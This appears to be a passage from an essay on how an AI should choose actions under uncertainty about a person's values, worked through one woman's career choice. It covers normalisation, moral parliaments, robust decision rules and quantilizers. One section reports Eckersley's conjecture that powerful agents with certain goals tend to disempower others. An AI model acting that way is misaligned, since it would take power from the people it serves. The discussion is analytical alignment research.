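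The symmetry should break because people do not find the mirror images believable. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose true aim is to make nails and whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximises the proxy produces a great deal of metal and hardly any nails. This outcome scores very highly under the mirror image of the true aim, which is twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, but no factory owner wants it. Armstrong therefore requires the true utility to be higher under some default policy than under the policy that is best for the proxy. If Ana's default is to stay in her present job, candidate 2 meets this condition, because it gives staying 6 and the promotion 0. The mirror image fails, because it gives staying 6 and the promotion 20. The errors no longer cancel, so the AI no longer maximises the proxy alone.

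It is doubtful how much this helps. One reader of the essay objected that if the error could be any function, the condition penalises only the one policy it mentions. An AI that had ruled out the promotion could still look for another way to raise Ana's income, such as a weekend job, without penalty. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* also objected that the mirror image is artificial, since its definition already uses the proxy. The reply was that, given the proxy, either function can be used to define the other. That seems mathematically right, and it means that the AI needs knowledge about people to tell the two functions apart.

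### Putting the candidates on a common scale

The averages of 5.8, 6.2 and 4.0 are meaningful only if a point under one candidate is worth the same as a point under another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify that assumption, and the answer depends on it. If the AI multiplies all of candidate 1's scores by k, the promotion scores 5k + 0.8 and the present job 3k + 3.2, so the promotion wins whenever k is greater than 1.2. Multiplying candidate 2's scores by more than about 2.8 makes part-time work win. A designer can therefore get any of the three answers by rescaling the scores, without changing any probability.

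Ana's record is of only limited help in setting a common unit for the candidates. The AI can derive one from her error rate if it assumes that her choices are equally noisy under every candidate. But that assumption is hard to defend, because candidates 1 and 2 differ in their accounts of how she makes mistakes.

This difficulty also arises in the philosophical study of moral uncertainty, which asks how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The rule that corresponds to averaging is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this rule at book length. Using it requires comparing the stakes across theories. Without a sound comparison, a theory that assigns enormous stakes can determine the result even if it is very improbable.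 If Ana's AI gave a probability of 0.001 to a fourth candidate that scored part-time work at 10,000, that candidate alone would add 10 points to part-time work, enough to decide the result.

The simplest remedy is range normalisation, which sets each candidate's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. Candidate 1's scores become 1, 0.6 and 0, candidate 2's become 0, 0.6 and 1, and candidate 3's become 0, 1 and 0.33. The averages are 0.50, 0.68 and 0.37. The present job wins by more than before because candidate 3, whose scores originally ran only from 4 to 7, now has as wide a range as the others.

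Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue against range normalisation with the case of Sophie. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, permitted or forbidden, so the difference between lying and telling the truth spans its whole range. Saving a family of four changes the utilitarian value by only about four twenty-billionths of its range. Under range normalisation, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

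Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation, which scales each theory's scores to have the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. They argue that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions, a principle they call equal say. A function that scores every option the same has no influence, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such flat function. For Ana's candidate 1, the nearest flat function gives every job 5.33, and the straight-line distance to it is about 7.1. For candidate 3, the distance is about 2.2. These distances are proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equalising them also equalises the variances. With other ways of measuring distance, the same argument supports other methods, including range normalisation. The paper's second argument is based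 on how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in its probability, and it also supports variance normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues present their conclusion as tentative.

Armstrong, who worked on the same project, came away with a different impression. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), he compares five methods and finds none clearly best, but reports that range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest, has the best formal properties. For example, it does not change when an option appears twice. Suppose Ana's employer offers the promotion with a choice of two identical desks, and the AI counts this as two options. The standard deviation of candidate 1 falls from 4.11 to 4.09, and that of candidate 2 rises from 4.11 to 4.24. Variance normalisation then gives candidate 1 slightly more influence, even though no candidate cares about the choice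 of desk. The two desks could share one option's weight, but the AI would then need a rule for which options count as the same.

Armstrong's later *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) uses a "random dictator" as its baseline, which picks one candidate according to the probabilities and takes the best option under it. Ana's random dictator takes the promotion with probability 0.5, part-time work with 0.3 and the present job with 0.2. This lottery is worth 6.2 under candidate 1, which is 3.8 below its best option, and 4.2 under candidate 2, which is 5.8 below. The method scales each candidate so that this shortfall equals 1, so candidate 1's scores are multiplied by a factor about one and a half times as large as candidate 2's. Armstrong himself points out a flaw: a candidate's probability counts twice, once as its weight in the average and once by moving the baseline towards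 it.

The table gives the averages for Ana under each method, including the mean-max normalisation that Armstrong used in his synthesis of partial preferences. Only averages in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Common scale | Promotion | Present job | Part-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Candidate 1 stretched by 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Range | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
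| Variance | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| Mean-max | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Random dictator | 1.70 | 1.77 | 0.99 |

The present job wins under all four normalisation methods, which is somewhat reassuring, though it wins only narrowly under the last. But all four methods scale the candidates using only the three jobs on offer, so removing one job can change the result. If the employer withdraws the part-time option, two options remain, and every method picks the one favoured by the candidates with more total probability. The promotion and the present job then tie at 0.5 each, although neither job has changed.

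Worse, the AI's recommendations can form a cycle. Suppose there are three equally probable candidates. The first ranks the jobs promotion, present job, part-time; the second ranks them present job, part-time, promotion; the third ranks them part-time, promotion, present job. In a choice between two jobs, the promotion beats the present job two to one, the present job beats part-time work two to one, and part-time work beats the promotion two to one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of their kind produces such cycles if it scales the candidates within each decision. They recommend scaling over all the decisions someone might face, using fixed prior probabilities. This removes the cycles and lets a decision matter more under one candidate than under another. They admit that people could rarely do this, because they would have to know where an option stands among all possible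 options.

### Is there a neutral scale?

Some philosophers think comparisons between moral theories are never possible, and others, including John Broome, think they almost never are. An example in the same paper shows why. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by the average wellbeing of their members, and total utilitarianism by the sum. One could match the two theories by assuming that they agree about worlds with one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then vast on the total view and tiny on the average view, so the total view determines almost every decision. If one instead matches them at worlds with an absurdly large number of people, the average view determines almost every decision. Both ways of matching the theories are simple, and neither looks more neutral.

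Equal say does not clearly avoid this problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if a decision matters little under a theory, the calculation should reflect that. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say captures how theories really compare. They claim only that it is a sensible way to keep extreme theories from dominating the result, or to reach a decision when no true comparison exists.

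When the candidates all describe one person, the AI has more information for setting a common scale. If all three accounts agree about how bad a broken leg would be for Ana, the AI could use the broken leg as its unit. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested giving one dollar the same value under every theory, and thought this more reasonable for value learning than for moral uncertainty. But an account on which Ana hardly cares about money would then give everything else enormous values, and an AI using this unit could scale candidate 2 well past the 2.8 at which part-time work wins. A broad basket of goods would be safer than a single one, but somebody has to choose the basket, and that choice is a judgement about Ana that her data may not support.

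### A thousand values that might matter

Besides the scale, the designer has to decide how several values combine within each candidate. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives an example in which this choice matters a lot. An AI has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things that people might value. It knows five that people do care about. People also care about exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI has no idea which. Spending x on something raises its level from 0 to the square root of x, so spending 200 raises it to about 14, and each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. Each possible set of 100 corresponds to one candidate utility function.

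An AI that considers only the five known values spends 200 on each. Each reaches 14.1 and the other 100 stay at 0, so the average over the 105 real values is 5 × 14.1 / 105, or 0.67.

Suppose instead that the AI maximises the expected mean of the 105 real values. A known value is certain to count, and an unknown one counts with probability 0.1. The best allocation makes the last unit spent on each value equally useful, so the level of each unknown value is one tenth that of a known one. Because spending is proportional to the square of the level, each unknown value gets one hundredth as much of the budget as a known one. If each known value gets x, total spending is 5x + 1,000 × 0.01x = 15x, so with a budget of 1,000, x is about 66.7. Each known value reaches 8.2 and each unknown one 0.82, and the expected mean rises to 1.17. Armstrong's plot shows about 0.13 here, probably because he used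 a divisor closer to 1,005 than to 105. The divisor doesn't affect how the AI spends the budget.

In Armstrong's last version, the utility function is the lowest of the 105 real values, and the AI maximises the expectation of that minimum. Any neglected value might turn out to be real and reduce the minimum to 0, so the AI raises all 1,005 candidates to the same level, just under 1.

| What the AI maximises | Each known value | Each unknown value | Expected mean of the real values | Lowest real value |
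|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five known values | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all real values | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of all real values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference between the last two becomes much larger when some values take more resources to satisfy. Armstrong makes up to 99 of the unknown values "stiff", so that they need 40 times the resources to reach the same level. With 40 stiff values, an AI that maximises the expected mean leaves those 40 at about 0.02 and the other unknown values at 0.83, even though there is an almost 99 per cent chance that people care about at least one of the stiff values. An AI that maximises the expected minimum brings every value, stiff or not, to 0.62.

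Armstrong reports that the second AI mostly neglects stiff values when there are few of them, gambling that none is real, and protects them all once there are about 40. This does not follow from the rules he states. With only one stiff value, the expected minimum is 0.90 if the AI gambles and 0.98 if it protects the value, so it should protect even one. His result does follow if a stiff value reaches only one fortieth of the level with the same resources, and so needs 1,600 times as much to catch up. The discrepancy affects when the AI starts protecting stiff values, but not his main point.

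Both AIs know exactly the same things about which values are real. The second is more cautious because its utility function has a different form. A mean allows plenty of one good thing to make up for the absence of another, and a minimum does not. Armstrong's reason for the minimum is that human value is fragile, in the sense that a world missing one important thing could be very bad however much it had of the rest. That is a claim about people, and an AI could be wrong about it. Acting on it cuts the five values that people certainly care about from 8.2 to 1.0. He notes that a softened minimum, like the one in his synthesis of partial preferences, would allow less conservative trade-offs. (The minimum here runs over the values inside each candidate. Judging an action by its worst candidate is a different rule, and it concerns the choice of action.)

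The example also makes the AI's task much easier by assuming that it has a complete list of what people might value and that more of anything on the list is never bad. Armstrong acknowledges both limits. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart* is part of a dispute over whether averaging defeats Goodhart effects when the list is incomplete.

### When following the likeliest candidate is optimal

The result in that example depends largely on diminishing returns. If each unit of spending produced one unit of value, an AI that maximised the expected mean would put its whole budget into the five known values. However much it had already spent, another unit spent there would certainly count, while a unit spent elsewhere would have a one in ten chance of counting. Diminishing returns also matter when a funder chooses between two causes. *Concave and convex altruism* shows that if both causes have the same diminishing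 returns, splitting the budget equally does more good than splitting it unequally.

For example, suppose the AI can split ten hours a week between raising Ana's income and freeing up her time, and consider only candidates 1 and 2, with probabilities in the ratio 5 to 3. With constant returns, all ten hours go to income. If the benefit grows with the square root of the hours, the best split is in the ratio of the squared probabilities, 25 to 9, which is about 7.4 hours for income and 2.6 for free time.

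In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) asks when it is right to optimise for one candidate reward function and ignore the other. His robot can step left or right along three squares. It earns 1 point per turn in the left square if one reward function is correct, and 1 point per turn in the right square if the other is. The robot gives the first a probability of 50.1 per cent and the second 49.9 per cent, and it can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there. Armstrong defends this policy, though it looks like a bad case of over-optimising a proxy because a difference of 0.2 percentage points has made the second reward irrelevant. He argues that someone who cared only about the second reward would have agreed to the policy before knowing which reward would turn out to be more probable, because moving back and forth wastes turns on the middle square, which earns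 no points under either reward function.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The two rewards exclude each other, so that no action serves both.
- Both are equally easy to pursue. Otherwise the robot's effort goes to whatever is cheap, and the real goal may be expensive.
- Returns do not diminish. If they do, even very slowly, the best policy returns to both squares again and again.
- The true reward is no more likely to be the improbable one. This fails if the learning method favours simple reward functions and the true one is complicated, and it fails completely if the true one is not among the candidates.
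- The robot cannot learn more. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, pointed out that a robot that can learn about its reward will almost always do worse by settling on a proxy.

Ana's case does not meet the first condition, because her present job serves every candidate reasonably well. If that job were unavailable, the average would agree with the best guess and favour the promotion over part-time work, by 5.8 to 4.0. Armstrong gives the robot a similar compromise, a square worth 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. Its expected reward is about 0.6 per turn, compared with 0.501 for staying on the left. But he also shows that if a square is worth 1.5 under the first reward and −0.1 under the second, the robot goes there and does slight harm according to the second reward, which is almost as likely to be correct. He considers the fourth condition the hardest to ensure.

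### Keeping more than one ordering

Some researchers prefer not to combine the candidates into one function. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He bases this on population ethics, where philosophers have found sets of convincing principles that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy.

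One of these results, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows. We start with a population of very happy people. Making them all a little happier and adding many people whose lives are barely good should not make things worse. Spreading welfare equally, at a level slightly above that of the added people, should be at least as good. Raising everyone a little further is better, and gives a huge population whose lives are all barely worth living. A last principle holds that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population like that. If we started with that happy population, this last step returns us to it. Each step was at least as good as the one before and one was strictly better, so the happy population would have to be better than itself.

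Eckersley proposes treating such a cycle as a sign of uncertainty, in one of two ways. The first is to use a partial order, in which two outcomes can be unequal without either being better. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle must be left undecided like this. If only one were, the others would determine it by transitivity.

The second is to give probabilities to complete orderings. Eckersley proves that for a cycle with n + 1 steps, at least one principle must have a probability of 1/(n + 1) or more of being violated. This is because every complete ordering violates at least one of the n + 1 principles, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/(n + 1). In the four-step cycle, the AI must give at least one principle at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. Eckersley argues that learning from people's judgements does not avoid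 this, because human supervisors' judgements contain the same conflicts.

Neither representation needs a common scale, since the AI only compares options within a candidate. But both provide less guidance than the average. If the AI ranks one of Ana's jobs above another only when every candidate agrees, it can't rank any of the three, because for each pair at least one candidate disagrees with the others. It could only rule out a fourth job that scored 5, 5 and 4, which every candidate ranks below her present job. Eckersley writes that an AI stuck in this way could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equal, search for a better one or do research to break the tie, though he calls none of these ideal.

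When the AI has probabilities over orderings, he suggests that it take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next most likely by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. The probabilities of being best are 0.5 for the promotion, 0.3 for part-time work and 0.2 for the present job. With a required margin of 0.1, the AI recommends the promotion, as it would if it followed the best guess. The present job, which is the compromise, comes last because an ordering shows which option is best under a candidate but not how much worse the others are.

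Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with goals that are open-ended and certain will try to disempower others in almost all cases, and that agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either. Yudkowsky's sealed box suggests a problem with the second conjecture: an agent that averages over its uncertain goals and cannot learn more behaves exactly like one that is certain. If the second conjecture is true, the reason must be how the agent acts on its uncertainty, or that it can still learn.

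### Bargaining between candidates

A parliament takes account of the strength of preferences under each candidate without first putting the candidates on a common scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006, and Newberry and Ord developed it. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning. This gives small groups something to bargain with, whereas majority voting would let a group with 51 per cent ignore everyone else.

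In Ana's case, candidate 1 has 50 delegates, candidate 2 has 30 and candidate 3 has 20. If everyone votes for their first choice, the result is the random dictator's lottery, worth 6.2, 4.2 and 4.9 under the three candidates. Choosing the present job would give 6, 6 and 7. That is better for candidates 2 and 3 but slightly worse for candidate 1, whose delegates would refuse. They could accept a deal in which ten of them vote for the promotion and the other 90 delegates vote for the present job. The resulting 10 per cent chance of the promotion and 90 per cent chance of the present job is worth 6.4, 5.4 and 6.7, which is better than the lottery under all three candidates. Stretching candidate 1's scores would not change this outcome, because its delegates compare the deal only with what they would otherwise get.

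Any other deal that sets the chance of the promotion between 5 and 30 per cent also leaves every side better off. Bargaining theory offers rules for choosing among these deals. The Nash solution maximises the product of the sides' gains. If each side is weighted by its number of delegates, this sets the chance of the promotion at about 20 per cent. Different rules give different answers, so using the parliament means finding the right bargaining rule instead of the right scale.

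Armstrong notes that if an outcome can't be improved for one utility function without making it worse for another, it also maximises some weighted sum of the utility functions. For instance, mixing the promotion and the present job is optimal if candidate 1's scores are multiplied by exactly 1.2, because the two jobs then tie. He therefore counts bargaining solutions as a kind of normalisation in which each candidate's scale depends on all the others and on their probabilities.

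A parliament has its own problems. Newberry and Ord leave open how its agenda is set, and they accept that every voting method has at least one serious theoretical defect. Their approach can also produce intransitive choices across decisions, a problem known from political theory and much like the circle of jobs that came from scaling within each decision. Ana might also reasonably object to an adviser that chooses her career by lottery.

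The AI can often avoid the lottery by splitting a resource such as money or time. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, funding each cause in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend it. The AI could split its ten hours a week of help for Ana by the same rule, but not the promotion, which she can only accept or decline.

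## Choosing an action and testing the choice

To advise Ana, the AI still needs a rule that turns its three candidates and their probabilities into a choice of job. One rule is to maximise the average score. Others use only the most likely candidate, or only the bad outcomes, and the rules do not all lead to the same job. In the formulas below, a is an action, pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, and Uᵢ(a) is the action's score under candidate i.

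### Following the probabilities

Under the best-guess rule, the AI finds the most probable candidate, m, and picks the action with the highest Uₘ(a). For Ana, m is candidate 1, so the AI picks the promotion. The rule takes little memory and computation because the AI stores and optimises only one utility function, and it needs no common scale. When nearly all the probability belongs to one candidate, ignoring the others usually does little harm.

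Its weakness is that the AI doesn't keep track of how sure it was. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The user pushes the arm away from a laptop, and because a table stands nearby, the push also moves it away from the table. The robot concludes that the user wants it to avoid both, although it has good evidence only about the laptop. Losey and O'Malley have the robot track its uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate and its likely error as noisy measurements arrive. If no more corrections are coming, they would have the robot avoid whatever it is unsure about, including the table. This is cautious only if avoiding the table is harmless, and it would be a mistake if the user wanted the coffee to go over the table.

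A second rule picks the action that is best under the most probability, the same figure that Eckersley's proposal for choosing between orderings uses:

P(a is best) = Σ pᵢ, summed over the candidates that rank a first

The promotion wins again, with 0.5. Splitting candidate 1 into finer versions can distort the best guess, but it doesn't change this result, because every version still ranks the promotion first. However, the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. It would still recommend the promotion if candidate 2 scored it at −1,000 instead of 0.

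Maximising expected utility, Σ pᵢUᵢ(a), takes the stakes into account and favours the present job, by 6.2 to 5.8. *AISC team report*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives the main argument for this rule, which is that no other rule does better on average if the AI's beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated. But the team also found cases in which a wrong prior greatly reduced the true utility the AI achieved. A designer who distrusts the AI's probabilities therefore has a reason to prefer another rule, even though the AI's own beliefs give it no such reason.

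### Guarding against bad outcomes

The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest score is highest:

choose a to maximise minᵢ Uᵢ(a)

The present job never scores below 6, while the promotion and part-time work each score 0 under some candidate. The rule uses no probabilities, so errors in the probabilities can't affect the choice. This is attractive when the AI couldn't correct its initial odds between candidates 1 and 2 however long it watched Ana.

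However, the worst-case rule needs the candidates to share a zero point as well as a unit. Suppose we subtract 7 from each of candidate 1's scores, which become 3, −1 and −7. Candidate 1 still represents the same preferences, and the three averages all fall by 3.5, so expected utility gives the same ranking. But the options' lowest scores are now 0, −1 and −7, so the worst-case rule switches to the promotion. Candidate 1 has more influence on the choice only because its scores are all lower.

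Minimax regret corrects this by comparing each action with the best one available under the same candidate:

Rᵢ(a) = max_b Uᵢ(b) − Uᵢ(a); choose a to minimise maxᵢ Rᵢ(a)

The present job has regrets of 4, 4 and 0 under the three candidates, so its largest regret is 4. The promotion has a regret of 10 under candidate 2, and part-time work has a regret of 10 under candidate 1, so minimizing the largest regret selects the present job. Subtracting 7 from candidate 1's scores changes none of these regrets. Multiplying its scores changes the choice only if the factor is above 2.5, whereas a factor of 1.2 is enough to reverse the choice under expected utility.

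Minimax regret is also flawed, because adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose Ana's employer also offers a posting abroad, which scores 17, −1 and 0 under the three candidates. The present job's largest regret rises to 11, because the posting is now the best option under candidate 1. The posting's largest regret is also 11, under candidate 2. The promotion's is still 10, so the rule now chooses the promotion, although the scores of the promotion and the present job have not changed.

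| Rule | Figure compared | Promotion | Present job | Part-time | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Score under candidate 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Promotion |
| Most probability | Probability of being best | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Promotion |
| Expected utility | Average score | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.0 | Present job |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 0 | 6 | 0 | Present job |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret (lower is better) | 10 | 4 | 10 | Present job |

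*Quantile Maximization* describes a family of rules that rank each action by a chosen quantile of its possible scores. The lowest quantile gives the worst-case rule, the highest gives a rule that judges every action by its best case, and those in between give milder rules. At the 40 per cent quantile, Ana's AI would compare scores of 4, 6 and 0 and pick the present job. At the 60 per cent quantile, it would compare 10, 6 and 5 and pick the promotion. A quantile doesn't reflect how bad the scores below it are, so a score of −1,000 for the promotion under candidate 2 would not change either comparison.

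### Trading the average against the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does take those scores into account. It is the average score over the worst share of the probability, where the designer sets the share at 1 − α. For a list of candidates, the formula is:

CVaR(a) = max over σ of [σ − (1 / (1 − α)) × Σ pᵢ × max(0, σ − Uᵢ(a))]

σ is a cut-off, and the sum totals how far scores fall below it. With α at 0.5, the worst half of the probability for the promotion consists of candidate 2 (probability 0.3, score 0) and candidate 3 (probability 0.2, score 4). The average score over that half is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. The same average is 6 for the present job and 0 for part-time work.

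Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, combine this measure with expected utility. Their method, BROIL, takes a posterior over reward functions and maximises

λ × expected value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1 this is expected utility, and at λ = 0 only the worst cases count. In Ana's case λ makes no difference, because the present job scores higher on both measures. It would matter if candidate 1 had a probability of 0.6 and the other two kept their proportions. The promotion would then average 6.64 against 6.16 for the present job, but its worst half would average 3.28 against 6. BROIL would pick the promotion only if λ were above 0.85. Choosing λ means deciding how much average value Ana should give up for protection against a bad result, and the evidence about which jobs she likes doesn't settle that.

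Brown and colleagues first tried the method on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement is expensive, while doing nothing is cheap on average but carries a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and measured risk over the worst 1 per cent. The factory never replaced anything with λ at 1, but with λ at 0 it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of ageing and always did in the last. Intermediate values greatly reduced risk for a small loss of expected value.

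In Brown and colleagues' second test, an agent saw one demonstration of a route across a grid of white and red cells, in which the demonstrator stayed on white. The agent then had to find its way out from a corner that the demonstration never visited, where the shortest path crossed red cells whose penalty it did not know. An agent that maximised the average reward took the shortcut. The agent with λ at 0 also crossed a red cell, because some of the sampled reward functions penalised white cells too, which made a long detour over white risky as well. That agent avoided red entirely only when they measured its performance relative to the demonstrator's. This baseline regret differs from the regret in Ana's table, which compares an action with the best one available. A cautious rule needs a reference point, and two reasonable ones led to different routes in this test.

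BROIL beat two earlier methods in this test, one that ignored risk and one that assumed the worst. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against. The result shows that BROIL achieves its stated aim, but it does not show whether that aim is right when the posterior is wrong. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee safety.

### Robots that hedge

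The original BROIL works only when the designer can list every situation and knows how actions lead from one to another. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends it to continuous movement in environments whose dynamics the robot does not know. At each step of training, the robot estimates how its current behaviour would score under every sampled reward function, finds those under which it does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next update.

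In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster through a grey region of uncertain value:

| Value of the grey region | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average is +5, so a robot that maximises expected value should go through the region, but the worst 10% of outcomes by probability average −270. As expected, the robot cut straight across at high values of λ, partly avoided the region at 0.45, and took a long way round at low values. But at λ = 0, training became unstable, and the robot did worse than at λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases. Considering only bad outcomes can therefore make even the worst cases worse, because it makes the optimisation harder.

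Javed and colleagues also tested robots that had to infer the reward, which is closer to Ana's situation. In one test, a robot learned from three comparisons between demonstrations how to collect rubbish. Good behaviour in the demonstrations mostly coincided with being on the white floor, so the robot could not infer from the data which of the two the person valued.

| Rule for choosing behaviour | Pieces collected | Steps in the forbidden grey area |
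|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Average reward over the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Average and worst cases combined (λ = 0.8) | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The single best estimate gave the white floor a small positive value, and the robot using it seems to have simply stayed there. Under the average reward, the white floor was worth about as much as rubbish. But many of the sampled reward functions gave the white floor a negative value, so a robot that also had to do well under those could not earn its reward by standing there and collected rubbish instead.

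This is good evidence that hedging can protect a robot from a misleading posterior. Expected utility did badly here because the average was wrong about the floor, the weakness that *AISC team report* warns about. It is less clear how far the result extends, because Javed and colleagues built the task to be ambiguous and reported the best λ they tried, 0.8. The best value was 0.3 in an Atari boxing game, and they reported results at 0.15 for a robot arm. Someone who deploys such a system has to choose λ before knowing which value works.

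*Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes the strategy as hedging across the possible reward functions rather than trying to identify the right one. Researchers have since applied similar pessimism to training language models.

### Sampling from a trusted range of actions

All these rules pick the action with the best score. If the AI searches through enough actions, it may find one that looks excellent only because every candidate utility function gives it too high a score. A quantilizer limits this danger by not always taking the top action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a program that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

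A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks them by utility, keeps the best share q, and picks at random from that share:

P(a) = γ(a) / q if a is in the best share q, and 0 otherwise

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so expected harm can't rise by more than that factor. The designer does not need to know which actions are harmful, or why.

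Suppose career advisers would suggest 1,000 different plans for Ana, all equally often. One of them is to borrow against her house and buy her employer's shares. The AI's utility function mistakenly ranks this plan first, so a maximiser will choose it. A quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it if q is 0.1, and a 1 in 10 chance if q is 0.01. *explained simply quantilizers* presents q as adjustable to one's tolerance for risk, since a smaller q makes the system both more effective and more dangerous.

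The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If a fifth of the advisers' plans were harmful, a limit of ten times that rate would exceed 100 per cent and give no protection. The risk also accumulates. A 1 per cent chance of harm in each of 50 separate decisions becomes about a 40 per cent chance of harm at least once. A quantilizer is also of little use when there are few options. With Ana's three jobs equally likely under γ, setting q at one third picks the top job, and setting it at 1 picks a job at random. The AI Safety Camp team hoped that uncertainty about goals would justify this kind of softened optimisation, but they were still working on tests of its performance when they wrote.

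### Three policies for treating back pain

Doctors face a similar choice of rule when patients differ in how much they care about pain, enjoyment of life and daily activity. In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) model a patient's utility as a weighted sum of such outcomes. They infer a posterior over the weights from questionnaires and define three policies.

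The mean policy maximises expected utility. The modal policy draws many weightings from the posterior, finds the best treatment for each, and picks the one that comes up most often, so it is the most-probability rule. The robust policy assumes the worst weighting within a region around the posterior mean, whose size depends on a number δ. Their proof turns this into a simple formula, which holds as long as the region contains no impossible weightings, such as negative ones:

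choose a to maximise expected utility(a) − δ × standard deviation of utility(a)

The scores of Ana's three options have standard deviations of about 4.4, 0.4 and 4.4. With δ at 1, the same formula gives 1.4 for the promotion, 5.8 for her present job and −0.4 for part-time work.

Zitovsky and colleagues also prove limits on how much expected utility each policy can lose compared with the best one. For a single decision under the modal policy, the limit is

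√((1 − s) / s) × standard deviation of the difference in utility

where s is the probability that the chosen treatment is the patient's best, and the difference is between that treatment and the one with the highest expected utility. For Ana, s is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the limit is 4.5 points. The promotion actually averages only 0.4 less than the present job. The limit is therefore loose, and it concerns the average. It does not rule out a score of 0 under candidate 2.

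They recommend the mean policy when the model of preferences is sound and the posterior is narrow. They recommend the modal policy when the posterior is wide and the aim is to give as many patients as possible the treatment that is best for them, and the robust policy when a bad match would have severe consequences. They warn that the robust policy's guarantee covers only variation within a correct model. If the posterior is badly calibrated, the region may not contain the patient's true preferences.

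This advice rests on the mathematics, because their simulated back-pain trial tested only the mean policy against other approaches. With 600 simulated patients, the mean policy improved on the trial's own treatment assignments by 0.177 points. Weighting the three outcomes equally for everyone gained 0.171, and knowing each patient's true preferences gained 0.190. Learning the preferences achieved about a third of the possible improvement over ignoring them, but that possible improvement was only 0.019 points. A designer should check how much the choice depends on a person's values before building an elaborate method to handle uncertainty about them.

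### Testing Ana's recommendation

Expected utility recommends the present job, and a few calculations show how far that recommendation can be trusted. The first removes dominated actions, those that another action matches or beats under every candidate. None of Ana's three jobs is dominated. A mixture of actions can also dominate. For instance, if a new job scores 7, 3 and 4 under the three candidates, none of the three existing options beats it under all of them. But a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the promotion and a 70 per cent chance of the present job does, with scores of 7.2, 4.2 and 6.1. The new job therefore cannot be the best choice, whatever probabilities the candidates are given, and the AI can drop it without deciding between them.

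The next calculation finds the probability at which the choice flips. Let p be the probability of candidate 1, with candidates 2 and 3 sharing the rest in their present ratio of 3 to 2. The averages are then:

- promotion: 1.6 + 8.4p
- present job: 6.4 − 0.4p
- part-time: 8 − 8p

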